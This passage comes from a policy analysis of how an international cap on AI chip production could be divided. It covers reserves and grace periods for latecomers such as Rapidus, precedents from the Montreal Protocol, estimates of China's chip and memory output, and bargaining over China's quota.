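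If negotiators preferred a parent-company rule, they could assign each fab to its parent company's home country as of a fixed date and ignore later sales. This would stop companies from moving quota by trading shares. But after a genuine sale, the fab's output would still count against the former home country's quota, even though that country had lost most of its influence over the fab. The agreement would also need a public list of process licences, and foundries would dislike disclosing the terms.

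False claims of origin should be penalised, and the triple deduction in the American agreement with China is a useful model. However, it would also magnify inspectors' mistakes. If they wrongly concluded that a country had mislabelled 10 units, the country would lose 30 units of quota, or 240,000 chips, worth $1.44 billion in rent at the invented price. The accused government would need a quick appeal to a body that neither the United States nor China could control alone.

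## Room for latecomers: growth allowances, reserves and grace periods

If negotiators based quotas on past output, Rapidus would get none of the sample industry's 1,000 units and Intel would get 10. To give latecomers more, negotiators could use four methods, alone or together.

| Device | How to calculate the latecomer's quota |
|---|---|
| Faster growth | Last year's quota plus a higher percentage than large producers receive |
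| Reserve | A share of a pool set aside from the cap |
| Delayed start | No limit, or only a loose one, until a fixed date |
| Credit for plants being built | Past output plus the expected output of plants begun before a cut-off date |

Extra units for latecomers either come out of the incumbents' shares or push world chip production above the cap.

### Why percentage growth fails the smallest producers

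At 6 percent a year, the usual minimum under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, Intel's 10 units would grow to about 18 in ten years. Intel would need 40 years to reach the 100 units it plans to make. Rapidus starts with zero units, so a percentage increase would give it nothing.

Most of the gain would go to the largest of the small producers. Suppose every producer that starts with fewer than 100 units grows by 6 percent a year, and TSMC gives up what they gain:

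| Producer | Quota now | Quota after ten years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 80 | 143 | +63 |
| Samsung | 50 | 90 | +40 |
| Intel | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Rapidus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TSMC | 860 | 749 | −111 |

SMIC gets more than half of the units TSMC loses, although China's claim raises questions that have little to do with being a small producer. A minimum annual increase would help the other small producers more. If each small producer could add 6 percent or 5 units a year, whichever was larger, then after ten years Intel would have 60 units, Rapidus would have 50, and TSMC would have fallen to about 645.

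### A reserve for new entrants

A reserve can give a newcomer a usable quota in its first year. The authority sets some of the cap aside and divides the rest by past output:

quota = (cap − reserve) × share of past output

A reserve of 5 percent, or 50 units, cuts TSMC's quota from 860 to 817, so TSMC supplies 43 of the 50. SMIC gives up 4 units, Samsung 2.5 and Intel 0.5. At the invented rent of $6,000 a chip, TSMC's contribution is worth about $2.1 billion a year.

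Intel and Rapidus could share the reserve in several ways:

| Method | Intel's total quota | Rapidus's total quota |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 34.5 | 25 |
| In proportion to plans not yet covered | 39.6 | 19.9 |
| First come, first served | Up to 59.5 | Possibly 0 |

Intel already has suitable production lines, so it could claim the whole reserve before Rapidus opened. The agreement could prevent this by limiting each applicant to half. Incumbents would object less if the reserve came from growth in the cap, which the MIRI draft allows for, than from their existing quotas.

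The EU's emissions trading system, in which industrial plants need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, has a reserve of this kind. For 2013 to 2020, the law set aside 5 percent of all allowances for newcomers. Part of that funded carbon capture and renewable energy projects, which left 480.2 million allowances. New plants and existing plants that increased their capacity could receive free allowances from the reserve. By January 2017, according to the European Commission (2017), 527 installations had claims on 114.1 million allowances for the whole eight years, and 76.2 percent of the reserve was still available.

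Low demand for the European reserve is weak evidence of how much a chip reserve would be used, because European heavy industry was building few plants in those years, while chipmakers are building as fast as they can. Some of the unused allowances went into the next reserve. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)538* (2024) puts that reserve at 331.3 million allowances at the start of 2021, made up of unallocated allowances and 200 million from a separate store of surplus ones.

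A European plant that got nothing from the reserve could still operate by buying allowances on the market, whereas Rapidus could not make AI chips without a quota unless the agreement let producers trade quotas. A reserve for chips would therefore matter more to newcomers than the European one does, and they would fight harder over it.

### Delayed starts under the Montreal Protocol

Article 5 of the original 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten more years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) per person a year (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). A country could not exceed that level during the delay. Its baseline would then be 0.3 kilograms per person or its average consumption from 1995 to 1997, whichever was lower.

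The ceiling was loose for populous countries. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, when world production of CFCs was a little over a million tons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. China's consumption averaged about 58,000 tonnes in the baseline years, much less than the treaty permitted.

The Soviet Union had wanted to use population more widely. *USSR Proposal for Article II* (UN Environment Programme, 1986) called for a worldwide limit on CFC production. Each industrial country would have received a consumption limit derived from that total and based on its population, while developing countries would have been exempt.

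Population would be a poor basis for AI chip quotas. At a hypothetical rate of one chip a year for every 1,000 people, Japan would be allowed to make about 123,000 chips, or 15 units in the sample industry. India would be allowed to make about 1.45 million, or 181 units, although it has no fab that can make competitive AI chips.

A ten-year delay would also be far too long. A tonne of CFCs did the same damage in 1999 as in 1989, whereas AI chips would be about 110 times as powerful after ten years if performance kept growing 1.6-fold a year. The delay would also raise total output to 1,150 units, 15 percent above the cap, if Intel and Rapidus made their planned 160 units outside the cap and everyone else filled their quotas. A delay of one or two years, with a fixed ceiling on output, would be easier to defend.

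The protocol also let industrial countries exceed their production limits to supply developing countries' "basic domestic needs", or to take over production from one another when plants closed. The percentages below are shares of 1986 production of the main CFCs.

| Stage | Ordinary limit | Extra allowed | Most a country could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, 1989–90 | 100% | 10% | 110% |
| Cut from July 1993 | 80% | 10% | 90% |
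| Cut from July 1998 | 50% | 15% | 65% |

The extra production started at a tenth of the ordinary limit and would have reached almost a third of it. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told the Los Angeles Times that the promised 50 percent cut was "only a 35% reduction". An agreement on chips could keep its exceptions from growing relative to the cap by setting them as a percentage of the current cap instead of past output.

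Extra production by incumbents could also replace some quotas for latecomers. The agreement could let TSMC make 30 more units a year for sale only in Japan. Japan would get chips much sooner and more cheaply than from Rapidus, but it would still depend on Taiwan. The parties would also have to define what Japan needed. In October 1988, a year after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, "basic domestic needs" was still on a list of terms for experts to clarify (UNEP (1988)).

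The way HFC baselines are calculated gives developing countries headroom. Under the current text of UNEP's *Article 5*, most of them can add 65 percent of their baseline for HCFCs, the older refrigerants, to their average HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022. Those that make HFCs can do the same calculation with their production figures to get a production baseline. A chip agreement could credit a producer with part of its output of other advanced chips. That would help Intel, which makes many processors for personal computers and servers, but not Rapidus.

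### Credit for plants already being built

Article 2(6) of the Montreal Protocol let an industrial country add the output of an unfinished plant to its 1986 baseline. The plant had to meet three conditions:

- the country had begun or contracted for it before 16 September 1987, the day governments adopted the treaty;
- national legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987;
- the country completed it by the end of 1990.

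The added output also could not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms a head.

The exception was for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan ran from 1986 to 1990. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that the Soviet Union could finish the CFC plants it was building. It is unclear how much production the country formally added to its baseline. With about 285 million people, its ceiling under this clause would have been roughly 143,000 tonnes a year.

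Russian production of ozone-depleting substances peaked at 118,000 tonnes in 1990 and fell to 12,070 tonnes by 1998, according to the World Bank. The peak came in the year of the deadline, but the Soviet economy collapsed soon afterwards, so the timing is weak evidence of a rush to finish plants. Foreign donors later paid to close Russia's factories. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* reports that Klaus Töpfer, then head of UNEP, said this would remove half of the world's production capacity for CFCs and halons.

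To apply the same test to fabs, suppose governments sign a chip agreement on 1 January 2027 (an invented date) and keep the protocol's intervals. A fab would qualify only if it had a basis in national law by mid-April 2026, was under construction or contracted before the signing, and was completed by mid-April 2030. The table leaves out the legal condition.

| Fab | Begun before signing? | Complete by April 2030? | Credit? |
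|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus, first fab | Yes; pilot line since April 2025 | Yes, on present plans | Yes |
| Rapidus, second fab | No; construction from fiscal 2027 at the earliest | Possibly; output planned for 2029 | Only if Rapidus signs contracts in time |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | Yes | Yes; production due in 2027 | Yes |
| TSMC, third Arizona fab | Yes; since April 2025 | Yes if production starts in 2028 | Probably |
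| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intel, Ohio | Yes | Uncertain; due to open in 2030 | Borderline |

Rapidus's second Hokkaido fab is the difficult case. The company reportedly aims to start 1.4nm production there in 2029 (TrendForce, *Rapidus Reportedly Eyes 2029 1.4nm Production with 2nd Hokkaido Fab*, 2025). If a contract were enough to qualify a fab for credit, Rapidus could order a few machines the week before the agreement was signed and claim credit for the whole plant. The cut-off date should therefore fall before the talks become public, and credit should cover only equipment ordered by then.

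The legal condition suited a planned economy, but it would produce odd results for chips. Rapidus would meet it because the Japanese state invested 100 billion yen in the company under the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing (Rapidus (2026)), while a fab that TSMC built in Taiwan with its own money would not. Building permits and equipment contracts would be a fairer test.

Much of the credit would go to TSMC, the largest incumbent. In the sample industry, unfinished plants account for 300 planned units, with 180 at TSMC's Arizona site, 60 at Samsung's Texas site and 60 at Rapidus. Adding these units raises the total baseline to 1,300. Because the cap stays at 1,000, each producer gets 10/13 of its new baseline. Rapidus receives 46 units and Samsung rises from 50 to 85. TSMC falls only from 860 to 800, while SMIC drops to 62 and Intel to 8. If governments instead added the credits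 to the cap, as the Montreal Protocol added them to a country's own limit, the cap would rise by 30 percent.

### How small a quota can be and still pay for a fab

A quota may be too small to keep a leading-edge fab in business. A factory's minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which its cost per unit gets close to the lowest it can reach. This scale is high for fabs because developing a process costs the same whether the fab makes a thousand wafers or a million.

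Rapidus plans to start with 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year (Tom's Hardware, *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*). Japan's economy ministry expects the 2-nanometre project to cost about 2.6 trillion yen in research and development and 1.6 trillion in investment for volume production (METI, *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*). The total is about $28 billion at 150 yen to the dollar.

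The next table spreads this cost over five years of production, without interest:

fixed cost per wafer = investment / (60 months × wafers per month)

| Wafers per month | Production investment only | Including research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | $30,000 | $78,000 |
| 25,000 | $7,100 | $18,700 |

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers sell for $17,000 to $22,000. If Rapidus made 6,000 wafers a month, it could not recover even its production investment at those prices. The table somewhat overstates the problem, since a permanently small fab would need fewer machines. But research and development alone would cost about $48,000 a wafer.

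Suppose Rapidus could charge $25,000 a wafer and spent $7,000 of that on materials, wages and power (both figures are invented). It would need to sell about 10,000 wafers a month to recover its production investment in five years, or 26,000 a month to recover its entire investment. The higher volume slightly exceeds its planned capacity, which helps explain why the state is paying for so much of the project.

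A reserve of AI chip quota would use only a small part of such a fab's capacity. A 5% reserve of the 16 million high-end AI chips that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2026 would be 800,000 chips. If each chip contained two processors the size of an H100, and each wafer yielded 29 working processors, as in the earlier Fab A example, Rapidus would need about 4,600 wafers a month to make them all. That is less than a fifth of its planned capacity and less than half of the 10,000 wafers a month it needs to recover its production investment.

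Rapidus would therefore have to rely mainly on chips that the cap does not limit. It plans to win orders for custom data-centre AI chips first and expand into chips for cars and robots later, so a cap would force it to reverse that sequence. It would also face stronger competition from TSMC if the cap cut TSMC's AI output, because TSMC would then have spare advanced production lines and would seek orders for the same phone, car and robot chips.

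Customers are already a weak point for Rapidus. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported in July that the company had about 60 potential customers but none committed to large volumes. METI cites Rapidus's estimate that world supply of 2-nanometre chips will fall 10 to 30 percent short of demand in fiscal 2030. Under a cap, much of that shortage might be in AI chips that Rapidus had no quota to make.

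A reserve would do more good if the authority concentrated it on one or two fabs, even though that would leave some countries without one. If five newcomers shared the 800,000 chips equally, each would use fewer than 1,000 wafers a month, and all five fabs would need permanent subsidies. The agreement could set a minimum grant and let governments pool their shares in one plant.

### Leaks, time limits and automatic expiry

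Japan has a reasonable complaint against quotas based on past output. Its support for Rapidus since fiscal 2022 will total up to 2.45 trillion yen, about $16 billion, according to The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production*. Japan committed this money when no cap existed, and TSMC built its share without one.

But any government with a subsidised fab could make the same complaint, and each exception would encourage others to ask for one. If the sample industry's reserve and construction credits were both added to the cap, output could reach 1,350 units. That is 35 percent above the limit governments had chosen for safety, before any small producer received a growth allowance. Counting every exception within the cap avoids this, because incumbents' shares shrink to make room for latecomers. The additional fabs would still be a danger, since a country that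 left the agreement could use them to make AI chips.

Expiry dates would stop a reserve from tying up quota for a fab that never works. Choosing the date is hard, as Rapidus shows. To stay on schedule, the company had to make working SRAM cells, the small memory cells inside a processor, by the summer of 2026. By November it had not succeeded and was still dealing with dust in its clean room, according to Bloomberg's sources, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *日本晶片國家隊前路坎坷 Rapidus 2奈米技術卡關…上市恐延宕*. Shilov (2026) notes in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that the company's individual transistors do work. Rapidus says it still aims to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028.

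If its quota lapsed at the end of March 2028, Rapidus would lose all of it after a delay of a few months, and Japan would press hard for an extension. A deadline of April 2030 would allow two years of delay, but the quota might go unused all that time. Gradual expiry seems better. If Rapidus held 25 units and lost 2.5 for each quarter it was late, a nine-month delay would leave it with 17.5. Meeting the deadline should also require chips that pass the electrical test. Article 2(6) required only a completed plant, and Rapidus could complete its building and still have no working SRAM.

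The Montreal Protocol's time limits worked fairly well for CFCs. Developing countries froze their consumption in 1999 and ended nearly all of it by 2010, but they had help. Article 5 links their ability to comply to financial aid and technology transfer. If a country reports that it cannot comply because the aid was inadequate, it does not face non-compliance proceedings until the parties have considered its case.

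Developing countries kept their special status after their delay for CFCs ended. The current UNEP text closed entry to that status on 1 January 1999 but sets no date on which a country must leave it. When governments limited HFCs, they gave developing countries new delays, with freezes starting in 2024 for most and 2028 for the rest. China still received a delay, although it was by then the largest HFC producer. A chip agreement could avoid this by checking each producer's output every year and withdrawing latecomer treatment once that output reached, say, 5 percent of the cap.

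Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to remove an exception with no end date, or to extend one that expired automatically. An expiry date would therefore be hard to evade, but Japan might not trust two other governments to grant Rapidus an extension.

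## China's own chip production inside or outside the cap

SMIC made only 80 of the sample industry's 1,000 units last year, but negotiators could not treat China like the other latecomers. Under the MIRI draft, China could veto the cap. Foreign export controls also reduce its output, and outside estimates of its 2025 output differ by a factor of four.

### How many AI chips China makes

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process in production. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reported that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity across all its production lines in the second quarter. Its newest process, N+3, packs transistors more densely than its predecessor. But a teardown showed that a Huawei phone processor is much less energy-efficient than foreign rivals, according to Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains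 and ongoing efficiency gap*.

Estimates of China's advanced chip capacity vary widely. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) says that in February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the country's advanced output at less than 20,000 wafers a month. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated SMIC's monthly capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called those figures conservative. DonanımHaber's *Çin, iki yıl içerisinde gelişmiş çip üretimini 5 kat arttırabilir* reports that the bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 for a wider group of nodes, 28 nanometres and below. These figures can't all measure the same thing, and some may describe installed machines while others describe finished wafers.

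SMIC does not publish its yield. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) repeats a rumour of about 30 percent for 7-nanometre chips, which is weak evidence. If each wafer holds 64 processors, 20,000 wafers a month at a 30 percent yield would give 4.6 million working processors a year, and 45,000 wafers a month at a hypothetical 60 percent yield would give 20.7 million.

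Both totals are far above the number of AI chips that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, is thought to have finished. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, collects several estimates for 2025. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) cites a higher one. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, reports shipments published by the Chinese news site Guancha.

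| Source | Huawei AI chips, 2025 | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Commerce | 200,000 | Forecast made in June 2025 |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 200,000–300,000 | Finished chips, limited by memory |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | Planned production |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by Phillips-Robins and Tan | About 800,000 | Possible production |
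| Guancha | 812,000 | Shipments in China |

Assumptions about memory probably explain much of the difference. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could obtain 1.5 million processors in 2025. Huawei's main chip that year, the Ascend 910C, uses two processors, so that would be enough for 750,000 chips if Huawei also had enough memory.

According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so some chips that Huawei sold in 2025 may contain processors from Taiwan. A host-territory rule would count those processors in Taiwan's baseline.

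Other Chinese designers are smaller. In 2025 Alibaba's chip unit shipped 265,000 AI chips and Cambricon shipped 116,000. All Chinese suppliers together shipped about 1.6 million. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83 percent in 2026. If total shipments grew at that rate, they would reach about 3 million.

Huawei is aiming for about 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. DIGITIMES forecasts 1.2 million high-end Huawei chips of all kinds for that year, and McGuire's deliberately high case is 2 million.

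### Memory limits and plans for 2027

Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production for now. The United States banned HBM exports to China in December 2024, and no Chinese company can yet make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, gets yields of only 20 to 30 percent on its most advanced HBM, while SK Hynix gets about 70 percent. CXMT planned limited production by the end of 2026 and an expansion in 2027. Huawei already sells chips with HBM of its own design but does not say who makes the memory.

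*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) instead emphasises the shortage of logic wafers. Both accounts could be right. SMIC may have enough wafers for the chips that Huawei can equip with memory, while smaller designers still struggle to get orders accepted. Some of those designers can use ordinary memory, especially in chips that run AI systems rather than train them.

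China aims to reach 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years and to add 500,000 more by 2030, according to Reuters' summary of Nikkei. In September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its training chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and it plans another version for the third quarter (The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*). Huawei expects each generation to roughly double computing power.

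A launch date does not guarantee that chips will be available in volume. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, had also warned that some new production lines might not start in 2026 because the company had bought important machines for them early but could not get the supporting equipment.

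### Wafers, chips and computing power

China's share looks much larger in wafers than in computing power, because SMIC gets fewer working chips per wafer and those chips are slower. The next table compares Huawei's share of world output in 2026 on three measures. The wafer figure is a rough calculation from the DIGITIMES forecast, assuming that every chip contains two H100-sized processors and that yields are 20 to 30 percent at SMIC and 45 percent elsewhere.

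| Measure | Huawei's share of world output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers used for AI chips | 11–16% | Calculated from DIGITIMES |
| High-end AI chips | 8% | DIGITIMES |
| Computing power | Under 4% | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's estimate compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, so Huawei's share of world output must be even smaller. The estimate includes chips made with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

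Comparisons of individual chips support the same conclusion. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that the best American chip had about five times the processing power of Huawei's best, and expected the ratio to reach seventeen by late 2027. That forecast used Huawei's older schedule, so it may be somewhat too high. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100. Huawei rates the 950PR at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the H100's rate, so its target of 750,000 950PRs would provide only about 380,000 H100-equivalents.

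If negotiators froze each country's share of the cap, Beijing would probably want quotas measured in wafers. China could then double its chip output by raising SMIC's yield from 30 to 60 percent without using more quota. Washington would prefer quotas measured in computing power, because every improvement at SMIC or Huawei would then use up Chinese quota. But Beijing might regret choosing wafers if SMIC stayed at 7 nanometres while TSMC moved ahead, since TSMC would then get more computing power from each wafer.

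Under parity, the preferences would switch. If China and the United States could each use 20,000 wafers a month, American fabs would make far more computing power from theirs. Beijing would then want limits set at equal computing power, while Washington would prefer equal wafers.

### Four arrangements for China

The table applies four possible arrangements to the sample industry. It uses the host-territory rule, and countries other than China divide the rest of the 1,000 units in proportion to their plans. The top row shows planned output in three years without a cap.

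| Arrangement | China makes | Guaranteed imports | United States makes | Taiwan makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 240 | None | 400 | 1,200 |
| Frozen Chinese share | 80 | None | 209 | 627 |
| Share based on plans | 120 | None | 200 | 600 |
| Parity with the United States | 185 | None | 185 | 556 |
| Smaller quota with imports | 60 | 90 | 214 | 641 |

**A frozen share** would give China 80 units, a third of what it plans to make without a cap. Its share of world output would be 8 percent, compared with 12 percent if everyone carried out their plans. In return, its competitors' output would stop growing. In three years, the rest of the world would make 840 more units than China under the freeze, compared with 1,520 more without a cap. The offer is attractive only if Beijing worries more about the size of the American lead than about its own share.

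Other governments would have to believe that 80 was an honest count and that China would not leave once SMIC could make more. The sample industry overstates China's share here because it assumes all units perform equally. If the baseline used Huawei's real share of computing power, a freeze would give it fewer than 40 units.

**A share based on plans** would give China 120 units and preserve the 12 percent share it expects without a cap. Other parties would have to believe that SMIC could triple its output despite missing equipment and China's lack of HBM. They would also have to accept new Chinese fabs that would remain if the agreement ended.

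Beijing could ask for much more by citing Nikkei's figures. Fivefold growth, from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers, would raise China's claim from 240 units to 400. Under the proportional rule, its quota would then be 185 units, the same as under parity. If Beijing claimed the full 600,000 wafers, its quota would be 577 units.

**Parity** requires choosing which American figure China should match. Fabs in the United States made 70 units last year, so parity based on past output would shrink China's quota. American companies design about four-fifths of the world's high-end AI chips, so parity in design would be impossible. In the table, China's claim equals the planned output of fabs in the United States.

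China would get equal status with the United States and a larger share than it expects to have without a cap. Taiwan would bear most of the cut in production, making 44 fewer units than under plan-based shares, while the United States would make 15 fewer. Taiwan would have no vote on this under the MIRI draft. To accept it, the United States would have to believe that China would otherwise refuse the agreement, and that inspectors could stop a much larger Chinese industry from supplying a secret project.

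**A smaller quota with guaranteed imports** would give China more chips sooner than any option except parity. In the example, China makes 60 units and buys 90, for a total of 150. The imported chips count against the quota of the country that makes them, so world output stays at 1,000. The MIRI draft tends toward this approach, since it would let members buy chips more easily than chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues reason that chips are useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep producing them for much longer.

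Phillips-Robins and Tan provide a way to set the size of the guarantee, although they wrote about American export rules and not a production cap. They want Washington to limit sales to China so that the United States keeps a chosen advantage in total computing power, and to sell only chips about as good as China's own. Applied to one year's supply, the rule would be:

guaranteed imports = American purchases / chosen ratio − Chinese production

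The United States now has roughly ten times China's computing power, and Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1. If American buyers took 700 units and China made 60 (invented figures), China could import about 28 units under a ratio of 8 to 1. Importing the 90 units in the table would make the ratio 4.7 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar has proposed allowing sales only while the ratio is at least 10 to 1.

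This formula would give Beijing a reason to dislike the bargain, since each additional unit made in China would cancel one unit of imports. Beijing has already put its own industry ahead of quick access to chips. It resisted purchases of Nvidia's H200 and later let a few companies buy limited numbers, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*.

Beijing would also have to trust the supplier. Washington has banned the H20, allowed it again and then approved the more powerful H200, all since the start of 2025. The agreement could raise China's production quota by one unit for every unit that sellers failed to deliver. But SMIC would have to keep spare production lines to use that extra quota, and the cap is meant to discourage such spare capacity. A monitored stock of chips in China would be a safer guarantee, though the chips would lose value as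 they aged.

### Export controls and the baseline

Beijing could argue that its past output is a poor measure of what its industry can do. ASML has never been allowed to sell SMIC an extreme-ultraviolet machine. American rules stop Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC, and Huawei can't legally buy foreign HBM. SMIC is running near full capacity, and customers want more chips than Huawei can supply. A freeze at past levels would commit China to a limit that reflects restrictions it never accepted. It would also reward the United States for holding back a competitor before the baseline was set.

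The MIRI draft would strengthen this objection, because its limits on equipment sales and fabrication research could keep SMIC behind. Chinese officials already tied progress on AI safety to the removal of the controls at talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to former American officials cited by The Korea Times.

Washington could answer that the controls serve much the same purpose as the cap: keeping dangerous amounts of computing power out of a rival's hands. A larger quota would give China through a treaty what the controls deny it. SMIC could not fill that quota without more machines and memory, so Beijing would use the quota to demand export licences. If China then left the agreement, it would keep the expanded industry. McGuire argues that computing power is the main American advantage in AI, and that Huawei's low output is evidence that the controls work. The United States would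 also give up its own growth under a cap, so it could say it had already made the larger concession.

Washington could add that nobody can calculate what SMIC would have made without controls. Any government could invent a larger output for itself under better conditions. The controls have also helped SMIC in one respect, by leaving Chinese companies with few other places to buy AI chips. Nvidia had 66 percent of the Chinese market in 2024, according to the investment bank Bernstein. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have bought more chips from Nvidia and fewer from SMIC.

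The export controls have clearly reduced the computing power China can obtain, but their effect on the number of AI chips SMIC makes is uncertain. This weakens Beijing's case for a larger production quota but strengthens its case for imports. Guaranteed imports would correct the distortion more directly than credit for chips that SMIC might have made. Washington would still have to relax its rules on finished chips, though not those on equipment.

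Either side could also try to change the baseline during the talks. Washington could reduce the Chinese output that inspectors would later count by tightening export controls. A bill before Congress, the Match Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of the older lithography machines that SMIC uses. Paul Triolo, an analyst cited by The Korea Times, expects China to respond to new controls by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in many high-tech products. A standstill on new fabs should also cover new export controls, or China would have little reason to accept it.

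Beijing might prefer to wait, because if CXMT masters HBM, a baseline from 2028 would be much better for China than one from 2026. Analysts quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) consider China's shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does. Ma writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so this is partly a political message.

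### The Chinese veto and uncounted production

Because the cap in the MIRI draft needs China's consent, Beijing could refuse every proposal until it received an acceptable share. Refusing would also hurt China, because production would continue without a limit and the American lead in chips would probably grow. Once the cap existed, China could block any cut to its quota, but it would need American consent for an increase. Before signing, it would therefore have good reason to demand a formula for later increases.

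China could also use its veto against individual fabs. If a fab had to stop making AI chips because inspectors couldn't monitor it, it could resume only when the agreement's technical body declared the monitoring acceptable, and each Council member can veto that body's decisions. Read literally, the draft would let China keep a TSMC fab from resuming AI chip production, and the United States could do the same to an SMIC fab.

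If China stayed outside the cap and made its planned 240 units, the other countries could keep world output at 1,000 units by sharing only 760. That would reduce Taiwan's quota from 600 to 518 and that of the United States from 200 to 173. Or they could keep their 880 units and let world output reach 1,120, which is 12 percent above the cap. On these figures, Taiwan would produce more even under parity than if the capped countries cut their quotas to offset China's uncapped output.

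China's bargaining power therefore depends on how much it could make outside the cap. If the memory shortage limited it to 100 units, the others could share 900 and Taiwan would get 614, more than it would under plan-based shares. Epoch AI's forecast implies that China's bargaining position is fairly weak until 2028 and improves as its HBM production grows.

Hidden production inside the agreement would have the same effect. The lowest and highest figures for Huawei's 2025 output differ by 612,000 chips, or about 77 units. If the authority deducted suspected Chinese output from everyone else's quotas, that difference alone could reduce Taiwan's quota by 52 units. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that a single yearly estimate would magnify such mistakes.

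Inspectors at SMIC could replace much of this guesswork with counts, but they would need unusually good access to unfinished wafers. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from wafer to finished product, compared with about three for similar TSMC processes (The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*). A line that started 10,000 wafers a month would have about 80,000 in progress at eight months each, compared with 30,000 at three. Inspectors would also have to find out who makes Huawei's HBM.

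Other governments might reasonably offer China a larger quota in return for that access. Raising its quota from 80 units to 120 would take 27 units from Taiwan and 9 from the United States. That is a small loss if the deal lets the authority stop deducting up to 77 units for chips that may not exist.

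## Dividing a ceiling on high-bandwidth memory

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds back Huawei, and governments could use HBM to limit other producers too. Almost every leading AI chip needs several stacks of it, so an agreement could cap HBM stacks instead of logic chips, or cap both. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron would make nearly all of the HBM allowed under the cap.

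### How memory makers build a stack

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. To connect the memory dies (single chips on a wafer) vertically, the maker etches narrow holes through each one, fills them with metal, and grinds the wafer thin. In SK Hynix's method, machines stack all the dies, heat the stack once to melt the solder between them, and fill the gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company is mass-producing 12-layer stacks of HBM4, the newest generation. Customers are testing 16-layer stacks, whose dies are about 50 microns thick. A stack can't be taller than 775 microns, or it would stand higher than the processor beside it.

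Taller stacks also fail more often. If each layer had a 99 percent chance of being added without a fault (an invented figure), 89 percent of 12-layer stacks would work, compared with 85 percent of 16-layer stacks.

The memory dies sit on a base die, which connects them to the processor. In HBM3E, the previous generation, memory makers produce the base die on a memory process. HBM4 mostly uses a logic process instead. TSMC makes HBM4 base dies at 12 nanometres, according to Hardwareluxx's *HBM4E und HBM5* (2026), and SK Hynix buys its base dies from TSMC. Samsung chose a 4-nanometre process for its base dies (I-Connect007's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition*). Micron makes its HBM4 base dies in-house, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). It reportedly plans to use TSMC's for the next version, HBM4E, in 2027 (TrendForce's *Micron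 More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026)).

The chip designer has to test and approve a stack before it can go into an AI chip. This step, called qualification, can disrupt a supplier's plans. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (June 2026) reported that Samsung had been the first to complete HBM4 qualification, while SK Hynix had trouble synchronising signals and postponed mass production to the third quarter.

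### Three times the silicon

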